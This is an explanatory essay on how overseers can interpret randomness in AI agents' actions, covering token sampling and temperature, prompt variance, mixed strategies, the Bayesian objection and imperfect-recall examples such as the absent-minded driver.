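# Reading the randomness in AI agents' behavior as strategy, noise or belief

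## How AI agents come to act randomly, and what a mixed strategy is

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses actions as well as text. It might run commands on a computer, edit files, place orders or answer customers. The language model takes in some text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Agents of this kind often act differently when they get the same task twice. The overseer, meaning the person or institution answerable for how an agent behaves, then has to decide how to interpret the difference. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, faced a similar problem long before language models existed. In their standard solution to many games, the players choose at random, and theorists still disagree about what that randomness means.

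*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-32B. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final action. The task in both runs came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and was to change one component so that a program can loop over its pages directly. The agent wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) in both runs, but the 94th differed. In the first run, the agent wrote that it would search for the component, then searched a single file and ended up putting new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it wrote that it would check the source code, then searched a whole directory and ended up with a working fix.

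Nobody had changed the model, the instructions or the task between the two runs. The agent may have varied its approach on purpose, perhaps because a fixed approach would make it easy to predict. It may have slipped in one run for no reason. Or the runs may have differed because of something the agent did not know, such as where the relevant code was. An overseer who has only the two logs could give any of these explanations, and they lead to different expectations about the third run.

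Splits like this are common. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, recorded 1,140 runs by agents built on six models and traced 60 percent of the divergence to the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs on identical inputs. The most consistent of its four models averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of actions, and the least consistent averaged 4.2. The outcome often varies between runs too. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 52.9 percent of its tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 percent in all five, so for more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would typically include both a success and a failure.

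### From scores to actions

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in everything written so far (the instructions, the agent's own earlier text, the output of any commands) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

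where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

In a vocabulary of just two tokens, with scores 1 and 0, the higher-scoring token gets probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73 percent, at temperature 1, and the other gets 27 percent. Temperature 0.5 doubles the scores, which makes the split 88 to 12, and temperature 2 halves them, which makes it 62 to 38. The split depends only on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. As the temperature falls toward zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so by convention "temperature 0" means the software always picks the top-scoring token.

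At any other temperature, the software then picks a token at random, a step called sampling. It generates a number between 0 and 1. With the 73/27 split, a number below 0.73 selects the higher-scoring token and any other number selects the lower-scoring one. These numbers normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that produces a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a developer who reuses it with the same model, prompt and temperature should get the same text, provided the model's calculations also give the same results.

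The new token joins the text, and the model computes fresh scores from the longer text. This is why small differences grow. Two independent draws from a 73/27 split agree about 61 percent of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$), and after five such draws the chance that two runs still match is about 8 percent. Most tokens are far more lopsided than that. But even if one token held 99 percent of the probability at every step, two runs would have only about a 37 percent chance of matching through fifty tokens. Once they differ, the model is scoring continuations of two different texts. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, the median pair of runs parted at token 5 at temperature 1, and at token 56 at temperature 0. (The Django pair also ran at temperature 0, so no draw separated the two runs; tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can tip a near-tie between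 tokens.)

An agent's action is rarely a single token. Most current agents first write a stretch of reasoning and then act, so the probability of an action $a$ given a prompt $x$ is a sum over every piece of reasoning $r$ that could come before it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of writing reasoning that always leads to one action, and a 50% chance of writing reasoning that always leads to another. Overall, the agent has a 50% chance of taking either action, even though the step from reasoning to action involves no chance.

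The temperature is set by the person running the model or the company providing it, not by the model itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own machine can choose the temperature freely. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, varied it from 0.25 to 2. For many of the leading commercial models, the company now controls the setting. Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave the temperature out of any request that has reasoning switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and Anthropic asks developers to omit the setting for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists temperature among the deprecated settings to remove. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a custom value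 but ignores it, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. An overseer who builds on one of these models therefore usually cannot choose the temperature.

Training still shapes the scores. If one token's score is far higher than the rest, the model's choice is nearly deterministic at temperature 1, and a modest change in temperature will not alter that.

### Randomness within one prompt and variation across prompts

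Suppose an agent picks one of two options in half of all recorded cases. Two very different kinds of agent could produce this record, and Foster's data contain something close to each. The record alone therefore doesn't show that the agent chooses as if by tossing a coin.

Foster asked models to choose between two actions, Top and Bottom, in a small game. The prompts referred to the actions by neutral letters, and Foster wrote twelve versions that differed only in which letters stood for which action and which action was listed first. The three open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, answered each version 40 times, each time in a fresh conversation. On one version, Qwen3.8 chose Top 18 times out of 40 when answering without writing out any reasoning. The prompt was identical in all 40 conversations, so this variation is called randomness within a prompt.

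Under the same conditions, Gemma 4 chose Top in exactly 50 percent of its replies over all twelve versions. It chose Top every time the prompt listed Top first and never when the prompt listed it second, so the split was even only because Foster had balanced the order. The replies varied across prompts, and anyone who knew the order could have predicted every one.

A standard identity in statistics separates the two quantities. Let $p_x$ be the probability of Top under prompt $x$, and let $\bar p$ be its average over equally common prompts. Then

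$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_x(1-p_x)}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_x}_{\text{across prompts}}$$

For Gemma 4, the total variance is 0.25, and all of it lies across prompts. For Qwen3.8 in the same game, the share of Top ranged from 45 to 92.5 percent over the twelve versions, so the wording clearly affected its choices too. But by the identity, about nine tenths of its variance lies within prompts, so its replies would have been hard to predict even for someone who had the full text of every prompt.

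Randomness within a prompt is the variation that remains when the whole text is fixed. It is harder to separate from differences between prompts when a model acts as an agent than when it makes a one-shot choice. The output of every command is added to the agent's prompt, so two runs no longer share a prompt after the first action on which they differ. The prompts for what an overseer calls "the same task" may also differ from the start, for example in the date given in the instructions or the order in which a folder lists its files.

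### Mixed strategies in a small game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A pure strategy is a plan that settles every choice without chance. In a game where each player chooses once, a pure strategy is one of the options. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, such as "Top with probability 0.6, Bottom with probability 0.4".

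The game in Foster's prompts is asymmetric matching pennies, which the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had earlier tested with human players. Its two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

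The number $k$ is larger than 1. Row wants their choices to match (Top with Left or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to mismatch. Raising $k$ increases Row's payoff from one of the two matches and doesn't change Column's payoffs.

A best response is a choice that maximizes a player's expected payoff, given what they expect the other players to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

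No pair of pure strategies has that property here. If the players are at Top and Left, Column can get 2 instead of 1 by moving to Right. Row then does better by moving to Bottom. After that, Column does better by moving back to Left, and then Row by moving back to Top, so the cycle repeats.

With mixed strategies it can. Let Row play Top with probability $p$ and Column play Left with probability $q$. Row's expected payoffs are

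$$\text{Top: } qk + (1-q) = 1 + q(k-1), \qquad \text{Bottom: } q + 2(1-q) = 2 - q.$$

If Top pays more, Row's only best response is to play Top for certain, and likewise for Bottom. Row can mix in equilibrium only if the two are equal, and setting $1 + q(k-1) = 2 - q$ gives $q = 1/k$. Column's expected payoffs are

$$\text{Left: } p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p, \qquad \text{Right: } 2p + (1-p) = 1 + p,$$

and they are equal only when $p = 1/2$. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium: Row plays Top with probability 1/2, whatever $k$ is, and Column plays Left with probability $1/k$.

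Each player's payoffs determine the other player's mix. As $k$ goes from 2 to 4 to 8, the equilibrium probability of Left falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, while Row still plays Top half the time, even though Row's prize has quadrupled. If Row played Top more often to pursue the bigger prize, as most people expect, Column's best response would be to play Right every time, and Row would never collect it. Even in equilibrium, Row gains little from the larger prize, because Row's expected payoff is $2 - 1/k$, which rises only from 1.5 to about 1.88 as $k$ goes from 2 to 8.

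When Column plays Left with probability $1/k$, Row earns the same from Top, from Bottom and from any mixture of the two, so Row has no reason to choose one half over any other probability. But the equilibrium requires one half, because at any other value Column would abandon $1/k$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes the resulting dispute over whether players in such an equilibrium actually use a randomizing device to choose, or whether the probabilities represent something else, such as an opponent's uncertainty about what a player will do.

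The same dispute arises with language models. A model that answers with a single token, Left or Right, has a probability for each by construction. Suppose the model's score for Right is about 1.1 higher than its score for Left. At temperature 1, the model then plays Left 25 percent of the time, which is Column's equilibrium mix when $k$ is 4. If a developer raises the temperature to 2, the same scores give Left 37 percent, and Row can now profit by always playing Top. Both distributions satisfy the definition of a mixed strategy, which doesn't specify where the probabilities come from or what they are for.

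If an agent in Row's position plays Top in about half of its runs, we can read its behavior in five ways, some of which can be true together.

- As a deliberate strategy, the agent randomizes on purpose, because an opponent who could predict its choice would profit.
- As hidden reasons, each choice follows definitely from details that only the agent sees, and looks random to anyone who lacks them.
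- As noise, the agent's choices scatter around what would serve it best, and no reason lies behind any particular miss.
- As an observer's belief, the one half measures what somebody else expects the agent to do, and the agent itself need not be doing anything random.
- As the agent's own uncertainty, the choices vary because the agent does not know which option is better, and their frequencies reflect its credence, its degree of belief, in each.

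## Randomness as a deliberate strategy

Game theorists traditionally explain a mixed strategy as concealment. An opponent who can anticipate a player's choice can exploit it, so the player should let a random draw decide, because nobody can anticipate the result.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, imagines a penalty kick in soccer where the goalkeeper has seen the kicker go right three times and so expects right again. The kicker may guess this and go left, but the goalkeeper may anticipate that too. The reasoning never settles, because each prediction gives the other player a reason to act against it. A kicker who tosses a coin avoids this regress, because the goalkeeper can't predict the side by understanding how the kicker thinks.

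Penalty kickers score much less often when the goalkeeper dives the way they shoot. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches. When kickers aimed to the goalkeeper's left, they scored 55 percent of the time if the goalkeeper dived the same way and 94 percent if the goalkeeper dived the other way.

### What a fair coin guarantees

The argument takes an exact form in ordinary matching pennies, a simpler game than the asymmetric version in Foster's prompts. Ann and Bob each place a coin on a table, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Ann wins a point from Bob; otherwise Bob wins a point from Ann. Suppose Ann plays Heads with probability $s$. Her expected payoff is

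$$\text{if Bob plays Heads: } 2s - 1, \qquad \text{if Bob plays Tails: } 1 - 2s.$$

The worse of the two is $-|2s-1|$, which is negative for every $s$ except one half, where it is zero. If Ann always plays Heads and Bob foresees this, he takes a point from her every round. If she plays Heads three quarters of the time, Bob can play Tails every time, and she loses half a point per round on average. If she tosses a fair coin, she breaks even on average whatever Bob does, even if he knows she is tossing it.

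In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player's equilibrium strategy secures the best worst-case payoff. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) describes this as a safety property. Theorists call the strategy minimax because it minimizes the player's maximum expected loss.

At $s = 1/2$ both expressions are zero, so Ann is safe, but she only breaks even against a Bob who always plays Heads, whom she could have beaten in every round.

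Outside zero-sum games, the safest mixture can differ from the equilibrium mixture, as it does in Foster's game. When $k = 4$ and Row plays Top with probability $p$, Row's expected payoff is $1 + 3p$ if Column plays Left and $2 - p$ if Column plays Right. The two are equal at $p = 1/4$, where Row expects 1.75 whatever Column does. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and also expects 1.75, but only if Column keeps to its own equilibrium odds. If Column always plays Right instead, Row expects 1.5. So an agent that plays Top in a quarter of its runs may be randomizing for safety, and an overseer who compared it only with the equilibrium would miss this.

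### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian player never needs to choose at random. They assign a probability to everything they are unsure about, including what the opponent will do, and then choose the action with the highest expected utility (utility is a number for how much the player values an outcome).

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let $\pi(b)$ be the player's probability that the opponent will choose $b$, and let $U(a,b)$ be the player's utility from choosing $a$ against $b$. If the player chooses each $a$ with probability $\delta(a)$, the expected utility of the mixture is

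$$\sum_a \delta(a)\Big[\sum_b \pi(b)\,U(a,b)\Big].$$

The bracket is the expected utility of choosing $a$ for certain. The whole expression is a weighted average of the brackets, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so some pure strategy is at least as good as the mixture. If Ann thinks that Bob will play Heads with probability 0.6, then Heads is worth 0.2 to her and Tails is worth −0.2. A fair coin is worth 0, because it picks the worse option half the time.

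Mixing lowers a player's expected utility unless every option in the mixture has the highest expected utility available. This condition always holds in a mixed equilibrium, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Lecture 14*. If one option had a lower expected utility than another, the player could gain by moving probability from the worse to the better, so the mixture would not have been a best response. But if all the options have the same expected utility, so does every other mixture of them. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann breaks even on average whether she tosses a fair coin, tosses a biased one or always plays Heads. The indifference problem is that she has no reason to use the odds that the equilibrium requires.

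Tossing a coin doesn't help a player choose between two equally good options. Zollman points out that if coins are allowed, the player has infinitely many equally good options, one for each possible bias of the coin.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, made the same complaint that players in equilibrium randomize only to keep others from deviating, not because they need to for themselves. He also doubted that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin".

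In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that the conventional meaning of "strategy" does not fit the way theorists use the word, and mixed strategies were one of his three cases. In their lecture notes, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that a child who plays matching pennies with fingers is mostly trying to guess the other child's choice or to mislead, rather than choosing at random. Tax authorities do pick people to audit at random, but they want taxpayers to know their strategy, and they care which audit rate they use. A player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among the possible rates.

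The tax example also shows where the Bayesian argument stops applying. The algebra treats $\pi$ as fixed, so the opponent's behavior can't depend on the odds that the player picks. But taxpayers who know the audit rate do respond to it. Likewise, if Bob learns $s$ before he chooses, he will pick whichever reply is worse for Ann, and her expected payoff becomes $-|2s-1|$. This is −1 when $s$ is 0 or 1, and 0 when $s$ is 1/2, so the even mixture beats both of its components. Icard's general condition is that randomizing can strictly help only where some mixture is worth more than the weighted average of its parts.

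The classical argument and the objection are both sound, then, but they concern different opponents. Against one who cannot learn the player's odds, a coin is at best harmless. Against one who learns them and responds, Ann can do no better than a fair coin. And if she otherwise expects Bob to toss a fair coin himself, even a small chance that he finds out her odds breaks her tie in favor of one half. (Icard's own main case for randomizing needs no opponent at all, because it rests on limited memory.)

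### A predictor who cannot foresee the coin

In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, philosophers study an extreme case of an opponent who can know a player's odds but not the outcome. A traveler must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and an infallible predictor sends Death to whichever city she will choose. If she settles on either city, Death will be there and she has no chance of surviving. Now suppose the predictor can foresee that she will toss a coin but not how it will land. Death then has to pick a city without knowing hers, and she survives with probability one half.

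Zollman accepts that the coin helps here, but only because it leaves the predictor uncertain where the traveler will go. Her own uncertainty is a side effect of the only method she has. She would do just as well if she were certain of going to Aleppo and the predictor could not foresee it, for example because her choice depended on a fact known only to her.

Poker players face opponents who resemble this predictor. A stronger player may work out how a weaker one thinks, or may learn the weaker player's habits over many hands. Zollman cites the professional Annie Duke, who found that whenever she changed her play against Erik Seidel, he adapted faster than she could. She switched to a strategy that limited her worst loss, and beat him. Randomizing protects a player against this kind of opponent, but not against one who has spotted a "tell", a mannerism that shows whether the player is bluffing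 in this particular hand, because the tell reveals the result of the random choice.

Zollman's more general worry is about what happens after the coin lands. Suppose a player strictly prefers a mixture to option A, and the coin selects A. The player now has an option they like less than the mixture, so they would rather not have looked, or would like to toss again.

His example is a traveler with no opponent. She can book a short trip with a tight connection or a long trip with a safe one, and she knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 percent. She judges each option by its lowest expected utility within that range, a rule called Γ-maximin. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, while the long trip is worth 0.2 without a delay, since she will resent the wasted hours, and 0.8 with one. The short trip then scores 0.3 and the long trip 0.32. A fair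 coin flip between them scores 0.46, because the two trips do badly in different conditions, so she strictly prefers the coin. But if it lands on the short trip, she is left with 0.3 and wishes she had booked the long one.

Whether it is safe to look at the result of a random draw depends on when the opponent commits. If Death has already set out when the coin lands, the traveler loses nothing by looking, because her chances are still even. But if Death can read her mind again as she packs for Aleppo, the toss is no better than choosing Aleppo outright, and she would want to keep tossing forever. An AI agent has the same problem if it writes its draw into its reasoning and then takes several more steps before acting, while an opponent who can still respond reads that reasoning.

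### How people mix

If people randomize to be hard to predict, professional athletes should be good at it. When a player follows an equilibrium strategy in a repeated contest, an outsider should find that the player succeeds equally often with each option they use and that each choice is independent of the ones before.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, checked both in ten tennis matches between top professionals. They sorted the points in each match by who was serving and from which side of the court, which gave 40 small games and 3,026 first serves. They could not observe the payoffs or the receivers' guesses, so they could not calculate the equilibrium odds, but they could compare how often the server won the point after serving left and after serving right. If the receiver is mixing correctly, the two rates should be the same.

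Over all the matches, servers won 64 percent of points after serving left and 65 percent after serving right. A test at the 5 percent level rejected equality in only one of the 40 games, where chance alone would produce about two rejections. For all the games together the p-value was 0.852, so the differences were well within what chance would produce. But the servers switched sides too often for their choices to be independent draws (p = 0.001). People who try to produce random sequences in psychology experiments also switch too often.

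Walker and Wooders also ran their tests on data from an earlier laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a simple card game 105 times. The tests rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 players and independence for 15, far more than chance would explain. Experience and high stakes may account for the difference.

Palacios-Huerta found support for both predictions in penalty kicks. Success rates did not differ significantly between sides, and players' choices did not depend on what they had done before. Penalties are a cleaner test than serves because the kick usually decides the outcome immediately and the goalkeeper has to move before seeing where the ball is going.

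Later studies with more data have had more mixed results. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million tennis serves. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players matched it more closely than lower-ranked ones. By contrast, Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, used evidence from professional baseball and American football to argue against the theory. They also objected that many of the favorable field studies had samples too small to detect departures from it. The original tennis study had only moderate statistical power. In its own worked example, receivers should guess left two thirds of the time, and if they guessed left only half the time, the test would fail to detect the difference in about 42 percent of attempts.

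Even perfectly equal win rates would not show that players randomize deliberately. If a server favors whichever side has been winning and the receiver adjusts in turn, the rates could converge without the server deciding to randomize. Walker and Wooders allow that players may recognize the right mixture only subconsciously. The tennis data are better evidence that players respond to their opponents than that they deliberately randomize.

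The most direct evidence of deliberate randomizing comes from people who paid for it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. For some questions, students could give up one token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a coin for them, and 29 percent did so at least once. In another part of the experiment, the students knew that they would answer each question three times in a row, and 71 percent changed their answer at least once, almost always on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Of those who did, 79 percent said it was deliberate, and they typically talked about hedging or diversifying. But only one randomly chosen answer from these parts of the experiment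 counted for pay, so they did not have several payoffs to diversify across.

People seem to randomize even when it costs them money. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 students make each of a series of choices twenty times. One choice was between an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of winning \$25 instead of \$5, so each pick of the worse bet gave up \$12 on average. Some of the other tasks were games against human opponents. Just over half of the participants (52 percent) varied their choices in all four kinds of task, including the kind in which one bet was plainly better. Their randomizing between bets may have been deliberate, but it was not concealment, because nobody was trying to predict which bet they would pick.

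Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible explanations for mixing and concluded that most of it is ordinary variability in choice and only a small share comes from a taste for mixtures. If so, some people who say they varied their answers on purpose may be explaining their own noise after the fact. An overseer should treat an agent's statement that it was being deliberately unpredictable with the same caution.

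### When an agent's randomness counts as strategy

For an agent's randomness to be strategic in the sense of the concealment argument, three conditions must hold.

- **Control:** the agent determines the probabilities.
- **Concealment:** the opponent can't see the outcome of the draw before committing to a response.
- **Responsiveness:** the probabilities change with the opponent's incentives, in the way needed to stop the opponent from profiting.

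An agent does not control its own randomness when a developer sets the temperature. One could count the developer and the agent as a single player, and a developer might well raise the temperature to make an agent harder to exploit. But a higher temperature makes every token choice more random, including the ones that must be right for a command to run.

Temperature alone can't make an agent's randomness respond to the other player's payoffs either. In Foster's game, Column should play Left with probability $1/k$. At temperature 1, this requires the score for Right to exceed the score for Left by $\ln(k-1)$, which is 0 when $k$ is 2, about 1.1 when $k$ is 4 and about 1.9 when $k$ is 8. A fixed temperature only rescales the gap the model computes, so the model itself has to make that gap depend on Row's payoffs.

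Training might make an agent's randomness strategic. If a model plays many rounds against opponents who learn its habits, predictable play loses, so training shifts the model's scores toward probabilities that opponents can't exploit. The agent would then randomize because being unpredictable helps, even if it never decided to randomize during any single run. Whether that counts as control is partly a matter of definition, as it is for a tennis player who varies shots subconsciously, but the probabilities would at least come from the agent and serve its ends.

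This depends on the training opponents. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, expected payoff is linear in the probabilities with which the agent chooses its options, so training pushes the agent toward a pure strategy, unless the options have the same expected payoff, in which case it favors none of them. A later change of temperature would also spoil a well-learned mixture, just as the 25 percent in the earlier example became 37 percent.

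An agent that can run commands can randomize more simply by working out the odds it wants, running a one-line program that draws a random number, and acting on the result. This gives it direct control over the odds. The draw stays concealed only if the opponent can't read the log in time and can't reproduce the number from a known seed.

An overseer can test from the outside whether an agent's randomness responds to its opponent's payoffs. In Foster's game, Row plays Top half the time in equilibrium, for every value of $k$. Suppose the overseer changes only Column's payoff when Row plays Top and Column plays Right, raising it from 2 to 3. If $p$ is the probability that Row plays Top, Column is now indifferent when $2 - p = 1 + 2p$, which gives $p = 1/3$. A strategic Row should therefore cut Top from half of its runs to a third, even though its own payoffs have not changed. This shift would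 not prove strategy, because an error-prone player who expects Column to favor Right would also play Top less often. But if the agent knows the new payoffs and still plays Top half the time, its randomness is probably not strategic.

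## Randomness as a substitute for memory

An agent with too little memory can gain from randomizing even when nobody is trying to predict it. Icard argues this for an agent that is ideal in every other respect and can work out the best plan without effort. The Bayesian argument that some pure option is always at least as good as a mixture depends on the agent being able to carry out every pure plan. A forgetful agent can't follow some of those plans, and the best plan it can follow may involve chance.

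### Thirty-five stop signs

Icard imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections. At each sign there is an independent 10 percent chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket costs 20, so skipping a sign costs 2 on average. Wear on the car compounds, so that $K$ stops cost $1.1^K$ in total. A plan with $K$ stops therefore has an expected cost of

$$2(35-K) + 1.1^K.$$

The 32nd stop adds about 1.9 to the wear and the 33rd about 2.1, so the driver should stop 32 times and skip three signs, in any order. The total loss is then 27.1, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 71 for always skipping.

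Now suppose the driver has no memory of earlier signs. All the signs look the same, so any rule without chance gives the same answer at every one, and the driver can only always stop or always skip. But a driver who skips each sign with probability $s$, by a new draw each time, has an expected cost of

$$70s + (1.1 - 0.1s)^{35}.$$

At Icard's suggested value of 0.1, this is 27.4. Compared with always stopping, the random rule saves about 70 percent as much as a driver with a perfect memory would. The officer is equally likely to be there whatever the driver does, so the saving doesn't come from fooling the officer.

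### A machine with two states

Icard's second example is about learning. An agent watches a series of coin tosses and has to guess which of two equally likely coins is producing them. Coin 1 lands heads 99 percent of the time and coin 2 lands heads 90 percent of the time. An agent with a good memory would count the tails, but this one has only two internal states, one for each guess.

The best deterministic version starts by guessing coin 1, switches to coin 2 at the first tails and stays there. After 100 tosses it is right 68 percent of the time. But coin 1 also lands tails eventually, so its accuracy falls to 57 percent after 200 tosses and to almost exactly 50 percent by 500.

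The best randomized version also switches to guessing coin 2 at the first tails, but each time it sees heads while guessing coin 2, it has about a 3 percent chance of switching back. When coin 1 is being tossed, it abandons the right guess about once in 100 tosses and returns to it within about 30. When coin 2 is being tossed, it abandons the wrong guess within about 10 tosses and returns to it only after about 33. In both cases it is right about 77 percent of the time, however long the series. A deterministic machine that waited for thirty heads before switching back would need extra states to count them.

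Animals may use chance in this way too. In an experiment that Icard describes, pigeons earned food by pecking left and right keys so that every sequence of a given length came up equally often. When only single pecks had to balance, they learned to alternate, and when pairs had to balance, they learned to peck left twice and then right twice. For triples, the best fixed pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the pigeons found it. Almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

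### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A driver is going home at night on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he reaches a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

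If he plans to exit, he always takes the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. He can't get home by any plan without chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. He then gets home two times in nine. Zollman, who is skeptical of most arguments for randomizing, calls this perhaps the strongest of those he has considered up to that point, because chance gives the driver an outcome that he couldn't otherwise reach.

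The driver has to draw again at each exit. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and follows the result all night, he either always exits or always continues, and his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1. If the driver in the stop-sign example drew once at the start, with a 10 percent chance of skipping every sign, the expected cost would be 32.4, which is worse than always stopping.

In game theory, a behavioral strategy makes a separate random draw at each decision, while a mixed strategy draws once from a set of whole plans. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes the difference as picking a new random seed at every decision point or a single one at the start. According to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), Kuhn's theorem makes the equivalence of the two depend on perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets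 what they knew or did. With perfect recall, any behavioral strategy gives the same results as some mixture of pure plans, so it can't beat the best plan in that mixture. For the absent-minded driver, no pure plan leads home, so no mixture of them does either. The equivalence also fails for the guessing machine, because by 500 tosses every deterministic two-state machine is close to chance, and no mixture of them can be right 77 percent of the time.

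Only some kinds of forgetting have this effect. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following earlier work by John Isbell, that a lone decision maker can gain from randomizing only if they can face what looks to them like the same decision more than once in a single run. If each decision comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities used there, so the Bayesian argument still applies. The absent-minded driver's $p$ counts twice, which produces the $p^2$. An agent that forgets what a customer told it but always knows which step it has reached therefore has no reason of this kind to randomize.

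### Whether the driver can keep to his plan

Piccione and Rubinstein present the example as a paradox. Suppose the driver has settled on $p = 2/3$ and then sees an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he puts the chance that this is the first at 3/5. If he can now choose a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p),$$

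which is highest at $p = 1/3$. He wants to change his plan, although he always knew that he would see an exit and his preferences are the same. The only plan that he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, but in the bar that plan is worth only about 1.19.

In the main reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no inconsistency. They say the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and should treat his behavior at the other one as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth $\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4 = 1.6$, and continuing is worth $\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1 = 1.6$. He therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, although the indifference problem returns.

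Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, object that the driver will face identical circumstances at the other exit, so it is odd for him to assume that changing his mind at one exit is no evidence of what he does at the other. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may reach an exit first. This also supports $p = 2/3$, but it allows another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That equilibrium has an average payoff of 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he can't tell the two agents apart.

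Other replies question the driver's beliefs. Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on a disputed way of assigning probabilities to one's location. Milano and Perea (2024) hold in *Rational updating at the crossroads* that the driver does learn at an exit that he has not already left the highway, and they calculate that he should then continue with probability 0.53.

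The dispute matters less if somebody fixes the odds in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". A developer who programs an agent's odds is in the position of the driver in the bar and should choose 2/3. An agent that recalculates the odds at every exit could settle on worse ones.

### Fresh conversations and identical copies

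AI agents are often designed to forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the example of an agent that needs sensitive data for a while but should not keep it afterwards. It also notes that developers know exactly what such an agent will remember, whereas we rarely know this about people.

Suppose a support agent starts each conversation with no record of the others, and its company wants it to offer a survey to one customer in ten. The agent can't count customers across conversations, but it can make a random draw in each one that gives the customer a 10% chance of being offered the survey. Over 1,000 conversations, it will usually offer between 80 and 120 surveys. The draws have to be independent, though. If the software starts every conversation with the same random seed, the agent will make the same draw every time and offer the survey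 to everyone or to no one.

Many copies of one model working at the same time have a similar problem. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with the idea that a forgetful decision maker can stand for an organization of agents who share interests but can't communicate. If the copies get the same prompt and don't randomize, they all do the same thing. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a shared random number doesn't help them act differently, because every copy sees the same value.

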